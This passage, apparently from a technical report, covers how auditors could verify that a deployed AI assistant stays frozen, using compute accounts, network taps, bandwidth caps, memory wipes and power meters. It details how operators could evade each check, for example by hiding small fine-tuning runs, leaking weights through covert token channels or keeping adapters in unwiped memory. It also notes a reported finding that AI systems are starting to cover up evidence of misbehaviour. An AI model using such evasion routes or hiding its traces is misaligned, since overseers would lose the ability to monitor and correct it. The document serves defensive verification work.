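Dean and Larsen set out the most detailed plan for putting such accounts into practice. They aim to slow AI development by moving compute away from work that makes models more capable. The logs are the first of the plan's four steps.

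In the second step, the company adds up its GPU-hours, classifies each job using both AI and human judgement, and estimates its idle compute. In the example, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and development, 19% to serving customers, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse, and 4% to other research. Another 7% is idle, and the last 2% goes to customer traffic that the company later uses in training.

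The classification depends on what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but concede that the term is hard to define crisply. Rules for counting compute must also be hard to game. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for writing such rules without discouraging companies from managing risks responsibly.

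These categories do not quite fit the audit of a frozen assistant. A fine-tuning run that only made the assistant more cautious might count as non-capabilities research but would break the freeze. An auditor would need to add a category for all training, whatever its purpose, and record which model each job trained.

The third step is public disclosure, for example every two weeks. The company would publish its compute allocation, its methods, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. This should expose a large project under a false label. A project that used 5% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 79% chance of being included in 30 draws.

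A small project would usually go undetected. A cluster of 10,000 chips provides 3.36 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and 4% of that is 134,400. A mislabelled project of 208 GPU-hours, listed on its own, would have less than a 5% chance of appearing in the sample.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where a false statement has consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and moving to financial reports or direct regulation as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if errors might get them punished. But they note that executives could still lie, and that employees could conspire without their leaders' knowledge.

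In the fourth step, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen argue that the basic version would still not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They believe additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This is an estimate for a proposed system, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

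An error of 6% would be tolerable for the 15% cap on capabilities work that they discuss. If a company reported 15% and the error were six percentage points, the true share could be 21%, still far below the 66% in their example of a company without a cap. The same error would be too large for checking a promise never to fine-tune an assistant, because any fine-tuning would break that promise.

### How much would fit in the remainder

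Suppose that the 6% applies to the whole capacity of the 10,000-chip cluster, so that 432,000 GPU-hours a month are unexplained. At an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, they would provide

432,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

If the 6% applied only to the 64% of compute in capabilities research, the remainder would be about 276,000 GPU-hours, which would not change the argument.

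This equals the output of 600 chips working all month. A hidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the size at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply, would take about 16 months at that rate, and the discrepancy would show up in every month's accounts. Accounting accurate to within 6% would therefore make a very large secret run slow and hard to sustain. But one month's remainder is enough for about 62 runs at the draft treaty's threshold of 10²² FLOP. The auditor would have to reduce the error to less than 0.1% to rule out even one such run on a cluster this size.

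A useful update to the assistant could take much less. Suppose that the assistant uses 50 billion weights for each token, and that someone fine-tunes it on one billion tokens:

6 × 5 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about 208 GPU-hours, or 26 hours on one eight-chip server, and 0.003% of the cluster's month. The unexplained 432,000 GPU-hours could fit more than 2,000 such runs, or about 100,000 of the four-GPU-hour updates calculated earlier.

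Reinforcement learning needs more compute, but not enough to change the result. If generating the attempts took 80% of the compute, as in the earlier example, and updating the weights took 208 GPU-hours, the whole run would need about 1,040 GPU-hours, or 0.014% of the cluster's GPU-hours for the month. An operator that declared the attempts as inference would need to hide only the 208 GPU-hours spent updating the weights.

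The table shows how many 208-GPU-hour runs would fit in one month's unexplained compute, for different cluster sizes and error rates.

| Chips in the cluster | 6% unexplained | 1% unexplained | 0.1% unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 207 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 2,074 | 346 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 20,736 | 3,456 | 346 |

Only the smallest cluster with the smallest error has too little unaccounted compute for one fine-tuning run. At a 6% error, this would be true only of a cluster with fewer than five chips. To rule out a run on a cluster of 10,000 chips, the auditor would have to account for all but 75 seconds of each chip's month, and restarting a server can take longer than that. Compute accounting can therefore limit large training runs, but it can't by itself show that nobody fine-tuned a model.

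Shorter accounting periods do not solve this. In a single day the 10,000 chips provide 240,000 GPU-hours, and 6% of that is 14,400, still enough for 69 runs. Daily accounts do help narrow down when and where a discrepancy arose, so the auditor knows which servers and logs to examine.

Averaging over many chips is of limited help. If each chip's hours were wrong by 6%, randomly and independently, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total for 10,000 chips would typically be wrong by only 0.06%. That still leaves room for about 20 runs. Real errors are also unlikely to be independent, because one mistaken assumption about software speed affects every chip running it, and a dishonest operator would make sure the errors all favoured it.

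Checking the declared jobs by random sampling has a similar limit. If the auditor picks GPU-hours at random and each check is conclusive, a 95% chance of detection again takes about 3/f checks. About 50 checks would be enough to detect mislabelling of 6% of the compute, but detecting a single 208-hour run on the 10,000-chip cluster would take more than 100,000.

#### Giving the assistant its own cluster

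Based on the table, one practical improvement is to run the assistant on its own small cluster and allow no training there. It is also easier to verify that a cluster does only inference than that its training stays within agreed limits, according to Lui (2026) in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*. Lui warns against relying on this approach alone, but a laboratory could use it for the assistant and continue its lawful training elsewhere.

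On 64 chips, the 208-hour run would take up 0.45% of the month, or a little over three hours per chip. The auditor could plausibly measure usage that precisely with good power measurements and frequent recomputation. The four-hour update would still fit within the measurement error, so the auditor would need to check the weights too. Separation also works only if nobody can copy the assistant's weights to the operator's other machines.

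#### Deciding how much to leave unexplained

Some compute will always go unexplained, even when the operator is honest, so the auditor needs to know how much is normal. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, recommends testing a verification system before using it, to learn what false alarms it typically raises and why. For compute accounting, the auditor could supervise the cluster closely for a trial month and measure how much compute stays unexplained when nothing is wrong. If that is usually between 2% and 3%, a month at 6% deserves an investigation.

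How much uncertainty to accept is a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares AI agreements with the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over how many inspections to allow each year. The Soviet Union offered three and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A law on frozen assistants could similarly use compute accounting only to enforce a limit on large runs and rely on other evidence for small ones.

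### Compute outside the books

The calculations so far assume that the auditor knows about every chip. But the operator could rent chips from a company the auditor has never heard of, use a partner's data centre abroad, or leave some of its own chips off the inventory. None of this would affect the declared cluster's compute balance, which could still be perfect.

The two loopholes that most worry Dean and Larsen are external compute and the misclassification of capabilities work. They point out that both can happen without explicit deception. For example, a research team might rent chips on its own budget because the main cluster is full, and not think to tell the people who prepare the accounts. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company isn't doing either of these things. Someone would then have to ask the research teams before signing it.

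It is sometimes unclear whose compute to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and that people could reasonably disagree about whether to count this capacity as the developers'. The answer should be simpler for a frozen assistant, because any machine that holds a copy of its weights belongs in the audit, whoever owns the machine.

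Lifland also raises the possibility that a company could use another company's publicly available model for its AI research. No chips would then be missing from the first company's inventory, and the evidence would be in its payments to the other company.

#### Purchase and rental records

An operator's invoices, customs declarations and tax accounts should all show the same number of chips bought. A secret purchase of thousands of chips would cost many millions of dollars, which is difficult to keep out of all these records. A small rental is much easier to overlook. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 208-hour run would cost about $625, which an employee could put on a company credit card.

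An operator that expected the auditor to ask cloud providers for their figures might split a job among several providers or disguise it as something else. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or modifying workloads to avoid regulation, and argue that cloud providers could probably detect it. A run that fits on one server for a day would not need to be split.

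A recent US rule shows how far regulators currently go in tracking rented chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes the rule, which the Commerce Department's export control agency issued on 16 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The agency treats a data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as a potential violator.

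The rule could produce useful records of who rents large clusters. But 760 H100s provide about 547,000 GPU-hours in a month, enough for more than 2,600 of the small fine-tuning runs. ChinaTalk also says the rule does not currently cover data centres inside the United States, and doubts whether the government will enforce it.

Outside estimates of rented compute are still rough. In April 2026, ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's AI compute, but its newer model gives roughly a fifth. An auditor could hardly use such estimates to conclude that a particular laboratory had undeclared chips, though they show that rented compute is too large to ignore.

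#### Chip registries

A registry would record each AI chip when it left the factory, and then each sale, move and disposal. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to find. Few companies take part in making advanced chips, so the supply chain is relatively easy to monitor. Tracking chips would also help if an operator spread a training run over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest locating existing chips through declarations and inspections, then using cameras, or location checks built into the chips, to confirm that they stay in place.

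With a registry, the auditor can compare the number of chips the operator declared with the number it acquired. Suppose the registry lists 10,400 chips sold to the operator, 10,000 are in the declared cluster, and the operator can document that it scrapped 250. That leaves 150 unaccounted for, which could provide 108,000 GPU-hours a month, enough for more than 500 of the small runs. The operator would have to produce those chips or explain what happened to them.

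A registry would be least complete for chips sold before it began, and it would not include smuggled ones. To be practical, it may also have to leave out small numbers of chips, even though one server is enough for the small update. Finished models can occasionally provide evidence of unrecorded chips. ChinaTalk reports an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who concluded that six leading Chinese models showed signs of training on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled.

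#### Power contracts

Large data centres are easier to find because they need so much electricity. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts, including cooling. Contracts with power companies, applications for grid connections and orders for cooling equipment could point to an undeclared site. War on the Rocks notes that the buildings and their power sources are visible, and that an agreement could require a data centre to produce usage logs once inspectors had identified it.

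A single eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, less than a thousandth as much. It could run in an ordinary office building without a new power contract, so electricity records would be little help in finding it.

#### Tracking the weights

For the freeze claim, the auditor can also watch for copies of the assistant's weights leaving the cluster, since nobody can fine-tune it on outside chips without first moving a copy there. Scher and Thiergart similarly suggest monitoring a deployed model by using strong security to keep its weights inside one data centre and watching that data centre closely. At two bytes per weight, an assistant with at least 50 billion weights fills 100 GB or more. A transfer of that size should appear in network records, and limits on traffic leaving the cluster would make it slower and easier to notice. Neither would help if someone had copied the weights out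 of the cluster before the audited period began.

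## Checking the data centre when its records cannot be trusted

An auditor who suspects that a state is falsifying its job logs, chip usage figures and network counters needs evidence that is harder to fake, such as the signals in a cable, the time a machine takes to fill its memory, or the electricity a rack draws. The checks in this section use devices that the auditor supplies or can inspect, and most keep the weights and the researchers' questions secret.

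The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* combines several of these checks in Plan A, a scenario it recommends but does not predict, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan uses network taps, limits on traffic between racks, and memory wipes to show that chips are running models and not training them. At the optimistic end of the project's estimates, about 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. Slowing secret training on the monitored chips by more than about a thousand times would then achieve little, because a cheater would do better to use the unmonitored ones.

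That target suits a treaty against new frontier models but is too weak for checking that an assistant stayed frozen. Even if a check slowed the four-GPU-hour update from the earlier example a thousandfold, 64 chips could finish it in under three days.

All the checks also depend on physical control of the building. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a complete system for rival states. Cameras or guards would continuously watch who enters, which devices they handle, and how the auditor's equipment is wired. Inspectors would examine other parts at random. Neither side would trust a chip the other had made, even after inspecting it.

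### Hashing all traffic in and out

A network tap copies the signals passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting taps on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would hash all the traffic and send the auditor only the hashes, while the operator stored the traffic itself for use in a later challenge.

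1. As data leaves the building, a gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely and use to carry a hidden message.
2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries very little information.
3. It hashes the contents in groups of packets and sends each hash to the auditor, who records when it arrived.
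4. Days or months later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random.
5. The operator delivers the matching traffic to a sealed facility, which hashes it again and compares the result with the auditor's copy.
6. The facility reruns the request from the recorded weights and tells the auditor only whether the output matches.

The hashes prevent the operator from swapping in more convenient traffic after the challenge. A hash doesn't show what it covers, so the operator also supplies a list of which stretch of traffic contains which request. The auditor doesn't have to trust that list, because the facility opens the data and can check the list against it.

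#### Doing without a trusted chip

A tap might secretly copy the operator's weights if the auditor built it, or send false hashes if the operator did. The two sides could look for a chip they both trust, but Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single inspection method sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their design avoids this problem by using optical splitters, simple glass components that divide a beam of light between two fibres.

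A splitter on the auditor's line gives the operator a copy of everything the auditor receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else is leaving. The auditor can also watch the gateway's output to confirm that it overwrote the headers correctly.

The gateway needs random numbers for those headers, but a side that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a list of numbers before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their lists, and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its numbers honestly.

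#### What the taps would show about a frozen assistant

Even with the taps in place, someone could run an altered copy of the assistant inside the building. But its answers would have to pass through a tap to reach researchers outside, and if the auditor sampled one, the facility's rerun from the recorded weights should fail to reproduce it. This works best if the assistant has a cluster to itself and the researchers' other machines are outside the tapped boundary. Otherwise an altered copy could help with research inside the building without its answers crossing a tap.

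Such a boundary would also help verify the no-training claim. An assistant on a sealed cluster can start a job elsewhere only by sending a request out, and the taps would hash that request. The operator could delete the scheduler's entry but not the hash the auditor holds. Since job requests are few compared with ordinary answers, the auditor could ask to see all the traffic addressed to a scheduler rather than a sample.

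#### What could still leak

Cankaya and colleagues accept that some hidden messages could still get past the taps. The largest remaining leak is in the model's own answers. If the sealed facility accepts small rounding differences, the operator has a little freedom in choosing tokens and could use it to encode about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could leak 40 million bits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1 TB model in under three days.

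A small cluster would leak much more slowly. At the same rate per chip, 64 chips could leak 12,800 bits per second, so a 1 TB weight file would take about 20 years to leak and a 1 GB adapter about a week. These are worst cases in which the operator controls every answer and the chips are never idle. Exact recomputation, which Cankaya found possible on NVIDIA chips with complete records, would prevent most of this leakage because the facility would no longer have to tolerate any differences.

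An operator could also encode a message in the timing of apparent hardware failures. At the ordinary failure rate, the operator of the 200,000-chip cluster could send only about 1,000 bits a day this way.

The design leaves some gaps for other checks to cover. It doesn't limit hidden messages coming in, so someone outside could send the cluster an update disguised as ordinary requests. It doesn't cover signals sent by radio, along power lines or through heat, and it can't detect a job whose results never leave the building. It also doesn't cover undeclared data centres.

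#### Cost and readiness

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with the parts costing less than the labour. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that tapping the outside connections of a full-size data centre would cost less than 0.01% of what the data centre cost to build. Taps on the connections between servers would be harder to introduce because those connections carry far more data.

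The operator also has to store the traffic. When a service streams an answer, each token may travel separately with about 200 bytes of overhead. A 64-chip cluster at full load would then send about 26 MB per second, or 200 TB in 90 days, which fits on about ten large hard drives.

Nobody has yet tested the complete design on hardware. The team's Python simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a typical outside connection carries 100 billion. Stock exchanges and network companies already use the main components at high speed, so the gap looks more like an engineering problem than a scientific one. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) also mentions prototypes of physical taps by Ulyssean and Amodo Design.

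### Limiting bandwidth between racks

An auditor can look for signs of training in the volume of network traffic without reading its contents, because training across many racks needs far more communication than inference. Plan A therefore proposes removing the fast network that links racks for training. The remaining ordinary network is also fast, so it would need a cap. One suggested cap is 10 MB per second for each rack.

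A full update to a model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, is 1 TB. Under a cap of 10 MB per second, sending it would take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Ordinary training exchanges an update of that size at every step, perhaps every ten seconds, so the cap would make training about 10,000 times slower.

Developers have found ways to train with much less communication. The machines that trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, worked separately for 30 steps at a time. They then exchanged updates compressed to 1/146 of their usual size at four bytes per weight. For a model with a trillion weights, such an update would be

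4 × 10¹² ÷ 146 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁰ bytes,

or 27 GB, which takes about 46 minutes to send at 10 MB per second. If each step takes ten seconds, 30 steps take five minutes. One cycle would therefore take about 51 minutes instead of five, a slowdown of roughly ten times.

This estimate is uncertain. Covenant-72B is far smaller than the leading models, and only 20 copies of it trained side by side, whereas a large data centre would need thousands. Nobody has compared it with the same model trained in the ordinary way, so the compression may have reduced its quality. The ten-second step is also a guess. The slowdown at full scale could be much larger, but better compression could make it smaller.

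#### Tests and designs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried the idea on two machines with two NVIDIA A100 chips each. They measured the traffic between the machines while training two small language models, then while generating text, images and video. Training averaged 2 to 3 GB per second and text generation about 10 kB per second. Of the generation tasks, image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 MB per second, peaking at about 700 kB per second.

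They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which each machine works alone between exchanges, here for 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still produced bursts of 150 to 200 MB per second, which were easy to distinguish from inference.

The test used only four chips, and its software ran on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say the operator could easily falsify the readings. An auditor who distrusts the operator would need a separate device in the cable to enforce the bandwidth limit. They report that Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with programmable network cards.

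*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a stricter arrangement that would group chips into pods just big enough to run the largest permitted model, for example 72 chips. It would cap each pod's outside traffic at 125 MB per second and assign requests to pods at random, so that pods could not easily work together on training.

Lucid estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. The estimate comes from an AI-generated analysis of a system that Lucid has not yet built, so it needs independent checking. It also assumes that the auditor controls which pods sit behind which router. If the operator could choose, the factor might fall to about 25.

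Pods would be awkward for a research assistant. Lucid would restrict them to answering requests, so tools such as web search and code execution would have to run elsewhere. The restriction would disrupt researchers who debug models interactively or write their own low-level code. But with the tools outside the pod, every tool call would cross its boundary, where the auditor's devices could record it.

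#### Why volume is not enough

No bandwidth cap that allows useful inference can block a file as small as a 1 GB adapter. At 10 MB per second, the transfer takes 100 seconds. Lowering the cap to 1 MB per second would add only about 15 minutes and would leave little bandwidth for requests that include images.

The auditor therefore has to check the content of the traffic as well as its volume. An outgoing adapter would fail recomputation, because the recorded weights could not have produced it, but only if the auditor opened that part of the record. A rack using its full allowance all day would send 864 GB, and the adapter would be about 0.12% of that. The auditor would need about 2,600 checks, chosen at random by volume, for a 95% chance of finding it. Incoming files are easier to control if the gateway accepts only text requests in an agreed format.

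Reinforcement learning also weakens the case for relying on volume. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that generating and scoring attempts needs little communication. A developer could produce attempts with 95% of its compute under verification and covertly do the rest of the work with the other 5%.

Small updates may not need to send data over the capped links. Lucid's estimates don't cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning inside one pod, and 72 chips could complete the four-GPU-hour update in under four minutes. Bandwidth limits therefore provide useful evidence that nobody trained a large new model across many racks, but almost no evidence about whether the assistant stayed frozen.

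Their main attraction is that the operator reveals only how much data moved and when, and the data can stay encrypted. A basic software version would take a few weeks of engineering work. The cap would need an exception for loading the assistant, since a 1 TB weight file would otherwise take more than a day to arrive. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest first sending the weights to a server the auditor trusts, which would confirm that they were permitted before passing them to the cluster.

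### Wiping memory and reloading approved weights

An auditor who can't find out what is stored on a machine could require the operator to erase everything and start again from approved files. If the operator wiped the assistant's servers every night and reloaded only the recorded weights, an altered copy would last a day at most unless part of it survived somewhere.

Erasure is hard to prove because a compromised machine could falsely report that its memory was empty. In a proof of secure erasure, the auditor therefore makes the machine store so much unpredictable data that no room remains for anything else, then requests the values at randomly chosen locations. A machine that had kept some of its old files would lack some of the new data and could fail the check.

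Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments with this method. Sending enough random data to fill a rack, about 500 TB, would take two to three hours on a fast connection. Amodo instead sends a short starting value, and the machine computes the rest from it. Each stored value is a hash that depends on other values computed earlier, so the auditor can work out the expected answers without storing all the data.

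The machine could cheat by discarding values and recomputing them when the auditor asks, but a time limit on replies prevents this. Amodo's processor could compute about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, and the team arranged the calculation so that recreating any stored value would take at least 65,536. This slows the filling, because the machine has to compute many intermediate values that it doesn't keep.

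It also has to fill all its memory at the same time. If it wiped one drive and then another, the operator could move a file from the second drive to the first in between. For the same reason, machines that can communicate with each other have to be filled together, along with any network switches, which also have memory.

#### How long it takes

The results depend mostly on whether the machine has disks. Amodo estimates, from tests on a server with NVIDIA H200 chips, that it could erase the working memory of one GB200 compute tray (a single unit of a newer rack) in about 43 minutes. Doing this every night would take up about 3% of the assistant's running time.

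Disks are much slower to fill. Amodo took about an hour and 35 minutes to fill one 1 TB drive, because writing slowed sharply after the first 12 GB. Extrapolating from that drive suggests that a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take over 24 hours. The 24-hour figure sometimes quoted for a rack comes from this estimate, but Amodo did not wipe a rack. Writing to several drives at once might be much quicker, and Amodo plans to test that. Amodo had already corrected an error in its first published timings, so the figures may change again.

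#### What might survive

Some memory has to hold the program that does the erasing. Amodo erased more than 1.9 GB of the 2 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny computer. Amodo expects a stripped-down operating system could leave less than 1 GiB unerased on a large machine.

Disks may leave far more memory unwiped, because solid-state drives contain spare memory that a server can't normally reach. An operator willing to reprogram the drives' controllers might be able to use it. One outside reading of Amodo's figures gives about 110 TB of this memory for a full rack, more than a hundred times the size of a 1 TB model. If that is right, a wipe that includes such disks proves very little. The simplest solution is to keep disks out of the assistant's servers and load its weights over the network from a separate store.

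Even the smaller figure, 1 GiB, is enough to hold an adapter of a few hundred megabytes. A wipe would remove a fully fine-tuned copy of the frozen assistant's model but might leave an adapter that produced the same behaviour. It also provides no evidence of what the machine did before the wipe. The auditor would still have to sample outputs, and use taps to check that nobody sent an adapter out before the wipe and back in afterwards.

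Reloading is quick by comparison. A 1 TB weight file takes about 20 seconds to transfer over a 400 Gbit/s connection, if the storage can keep up. The auditor's server could hash the file in transit and block it if the hash wasn't in the baseline record.

A wipe doesn't require the operator to disclose any files, but the operator has to let the auditor's erasure program take complete control of the machine. As of late 2026, the method works on small computers and looks practical for the memory of large ones, but it is not yet ready for servers full of disks.

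### Requiring every output to stand alone

Each output of a frozen model depends on the recorded weights, the program that runs them and the text of one request. Training is different because each step depends on what the model learned in all earlier steps. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) builds a test on this difference.

They call a data centre's work compartmentalised if the operator can divide its traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, that stay within three limits:

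- no input xᵢ is larger than a set size
- no output yᵢ is larger than a set size
- computing yᵢ from xᵢ takes no more than a set amount of computation.

The computation can also use a fixed package of weights and code, which the operator commits to in advance. The operator has to show that it can reproduce sampled outputs within the limits. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, the code or anyone's queries.

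Suppose the limits allow requests of up to one million tokens, or about 2 MB at two bytes per token. A training run on one trillion tokens would need 2 TB of input, a million times the limit. It would exceed the limit on computation by at least the same factor.

The operator might instead present each training step as a separate computation. But each step needs the weights from the previous one and other numbers that the training program keeps. For one of the largest open models, this data would fill 10 to 20 TB. It would count as input because it is not part of the fixed package, and it is five to ten million times larger than the input limit. Reuter and colleagues argue that no frontier training run could pass their test, even with an algorithm designed to evade it.

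#### Whether the limits exclude small fine-tuning

That argument depends on the enormous gap between inference and frontier training. The gap almost disappears when the longest permitted request is compared with a small update, such as the earlier example of fine-tuning a model with 100 billion weights on 10 million tokens.

| | One request of a million tokens | Training on a trillion tokens | Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | Fine-tuning on 500,000 tokens |
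|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 MB | 2 TB | 20 MB | 1 MB |
| Computation | 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |

The 10-million-token run uses 10 times the input and 30 times the computation of the request. The 500,000-token run stays within the input limit and needs only 1.5 times the computation. An operator would reasonably ask for more leeway than that, because the simple rule for estimating inference computation leaves out some of the extra work that long texts require. A small adapter could also fit within the input limit. The three limits therefore don't reliably exclude small fine-tuning.

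In a stricter version of the test, the auditor could insist that the fixed package contain exactly the weights and inference code in the baseline record, and nothing that could train a model. An output from a fine-tuned copy would then fail to match, however little computation the fine-tuning took. The operator would have to disclose more, because the auditor would need to run the check on a machine it trusts and somebody would have to read the code. A sealed facility on the operator's premises could limit that disclosure to a pass or a fail.

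Compartmentalisation is still at the research stage. It also requires trustworthy taps, whose hashes let the auditor check that the operator has presented all the traffic. Without them, the operator could leave out any traffic that failed verification.

### Measuring power and other physical signals

Taps record what passes through a network cable, but a chip can work for hours without sending anything. Electricity meters help because a busy chip draws power whether or not it communicates. An auditor can clamp a sensor around a supply cable without connecting anything to the server's software, and the operator can't falsify the reading by changing a log.

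Power readings can confirm the idle time in the compute accounts, but they work much better on individual servers than on a whole building. A 64-chip cluster drawing 80 kW uses 57,600 kWh in a 30-day month. The half-hour job in the invented log would use about 5 kWh, far less than the error of a meter accurate to half a percent. A meter on the server running the job, read every minute, would show a clear rise in power.

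Power readings are much less reliable for distinguishing training from inference. The two often draw power in different patterns, but an operator can change the pattern. In one informal demonstration, a training program's power draw traced the rough outline of a reclining man while the program continued to train correctly. An ordinary-looking curve would presumably be no harder to produce. Power readings also can't show which weights a chip is using, so an altered copy answering questions would look like the original.

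The auditor should be even more cautious about a chip's own readings, such as its temperature or memory use, because an operator that controls the chip's software could falsify them. An outside sensor at least measures real physical conditions, even if the operator has manipulated those conditions to mislead the auditor.

Other sensors protect the boundary that the taps depend on. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes detectors for suspicious radio signals or sound from the servers, which could carry data out without a cable. To protect the operator's secrets, these sensors would send the auditor only an alarm. The operator and the auditor would both test them periodically.

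Meters and radio detectors are ordinary equipment, so an auditor could install them now. Interpreting the readings when the operator is trying to mislead the auditor is still an unsolved problem. Detailed power data also reveals how busy each server is throughout the day, which some companies would prefer to keep private.

### One hidden update, seen by every check

Suppose an operator has agreed to all of these checks on a 64-chip cluster reserved for the assistant, then one night secretly fine-tunes the assistant for half an hour on an eight-chip server. The bandwidth limit doesn't affect the job, because nothing needs to leave the server. The compartmentalisation test doesn't catch it either, because the training itself produces no output for the auditor to sample.

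The server's power meter records half an hour of heavy work. If the operator's log lists the server as idle, the two records conflict. If the log lists inference, the taps should have hashed matching traffic. Eight chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each would generate about 30 million tokens in that time, or about 6 GB of streamed answers, and it would be hard to explain why the taps had no record of them. This comparison is much less conclusive if the server was also answering real questions that night, because its power draw and traffic would not match as closely.

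The operator gains nothing from the altered copy until someone uses it. Its answers then have to pass through the taps, and any that the auditor samples and recomputes should fail to match. If the cluster is wiped the next night, the operator also has to save the changes, either in the small amount of memory that the wipe misses or by sending them out and back through a tapped connection.

Each of these steps carries some risk of discovery, and a cheating operator has to get through all of them every time. *A system overview* bases its whole design on this risk, because cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. But it warns that a state could build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in private. The auditor would then face only the methods that had worked in rehearsal, so the chance of detecting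 them might be lower than the separate tests suggest.

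## Running the audit and wording its result

The checks become an audit once the operator and the auditor agree on a schedule, access and what counts as a failure. The schedule in this section applies the methods from earlier sections to an audit that reports monthly.

### Agreeing on the terms

An operator with something to hide will refuse any request it isn't bound to accept, so the auditor needs the important rights in writing before the first day. These include the rights to read all the scheduler records an administrator can see, hash files on any server, keep a sealed machine in the building, and choose which staff to interview. The agreement should also set how much notice the auditor must give before a visit, perhaps two hours, and how long the operator has to explain a discrepancy. It must specify whether a job counts as AI-launched if the assistant submits it after a person approves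 it.

The two sides also need a rule for refusals to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation a refusal can count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. War on the Rocks recommends that the parties to an AI treaty define a significant breach and its consequences in advance. Once an auditor has found something, the operator has an incentive to argue that it is minor.

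The auditor should also attack the logging system before relying on it. In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on three weeks of this kind of testing at OpenAI. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own agents. METR also warns that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, which makes log security more important.

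### Collecting and keeping the evidence

| When | What the auditor obtains | Who keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Baseline record, timestamp, the random value that opens the commitment, inventory of machines and accounts | The auditor |
| Continuously | Hashes of the job log, daily commitments to the output log, weight hashes at each load, power readings | The auditor keeps the hashes and readings, an outside party keeps an encrypted job log, and the operator keeps the outputs |
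| Without notice | Recomputed outputs, whole-file hashes on chosen servers, storage scans, chip counts | The auditor keeps the results, and the weights stay in the sealed machine |
| End of the month | Traced training jobs, compute balance, suppliers' bills, interview notes | The auditor |

Records should be collected continuously because an operator can tidy up those it assembles later. Writing about federal legislation in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) similarly argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time.

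Visits should be unpredictable even after one has just taken place. If the agreement allows one visit a month and the auditor comes on the 4th, the operator knows that nobody will come again until the next month. The auditor could instead toss a coin each morning to decide whether to visit. That gives about 15 visits in a 30-day month, and the operator can't use earlier visits to predict whether the auditor will come today.

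An auditor that holds evidence is a target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. It therefore makes sense for the auditor to keep only a hash of the evidence when that is enough.

### Matching the checks to the level of distrust

| Operator | Suitable checks | Access required |
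|---|---|---|
| Honest but fallible | Hashes that the operator computes, a separate account for the assistant, a review of training jobs | Reports, read-only logs and conversations with staff |
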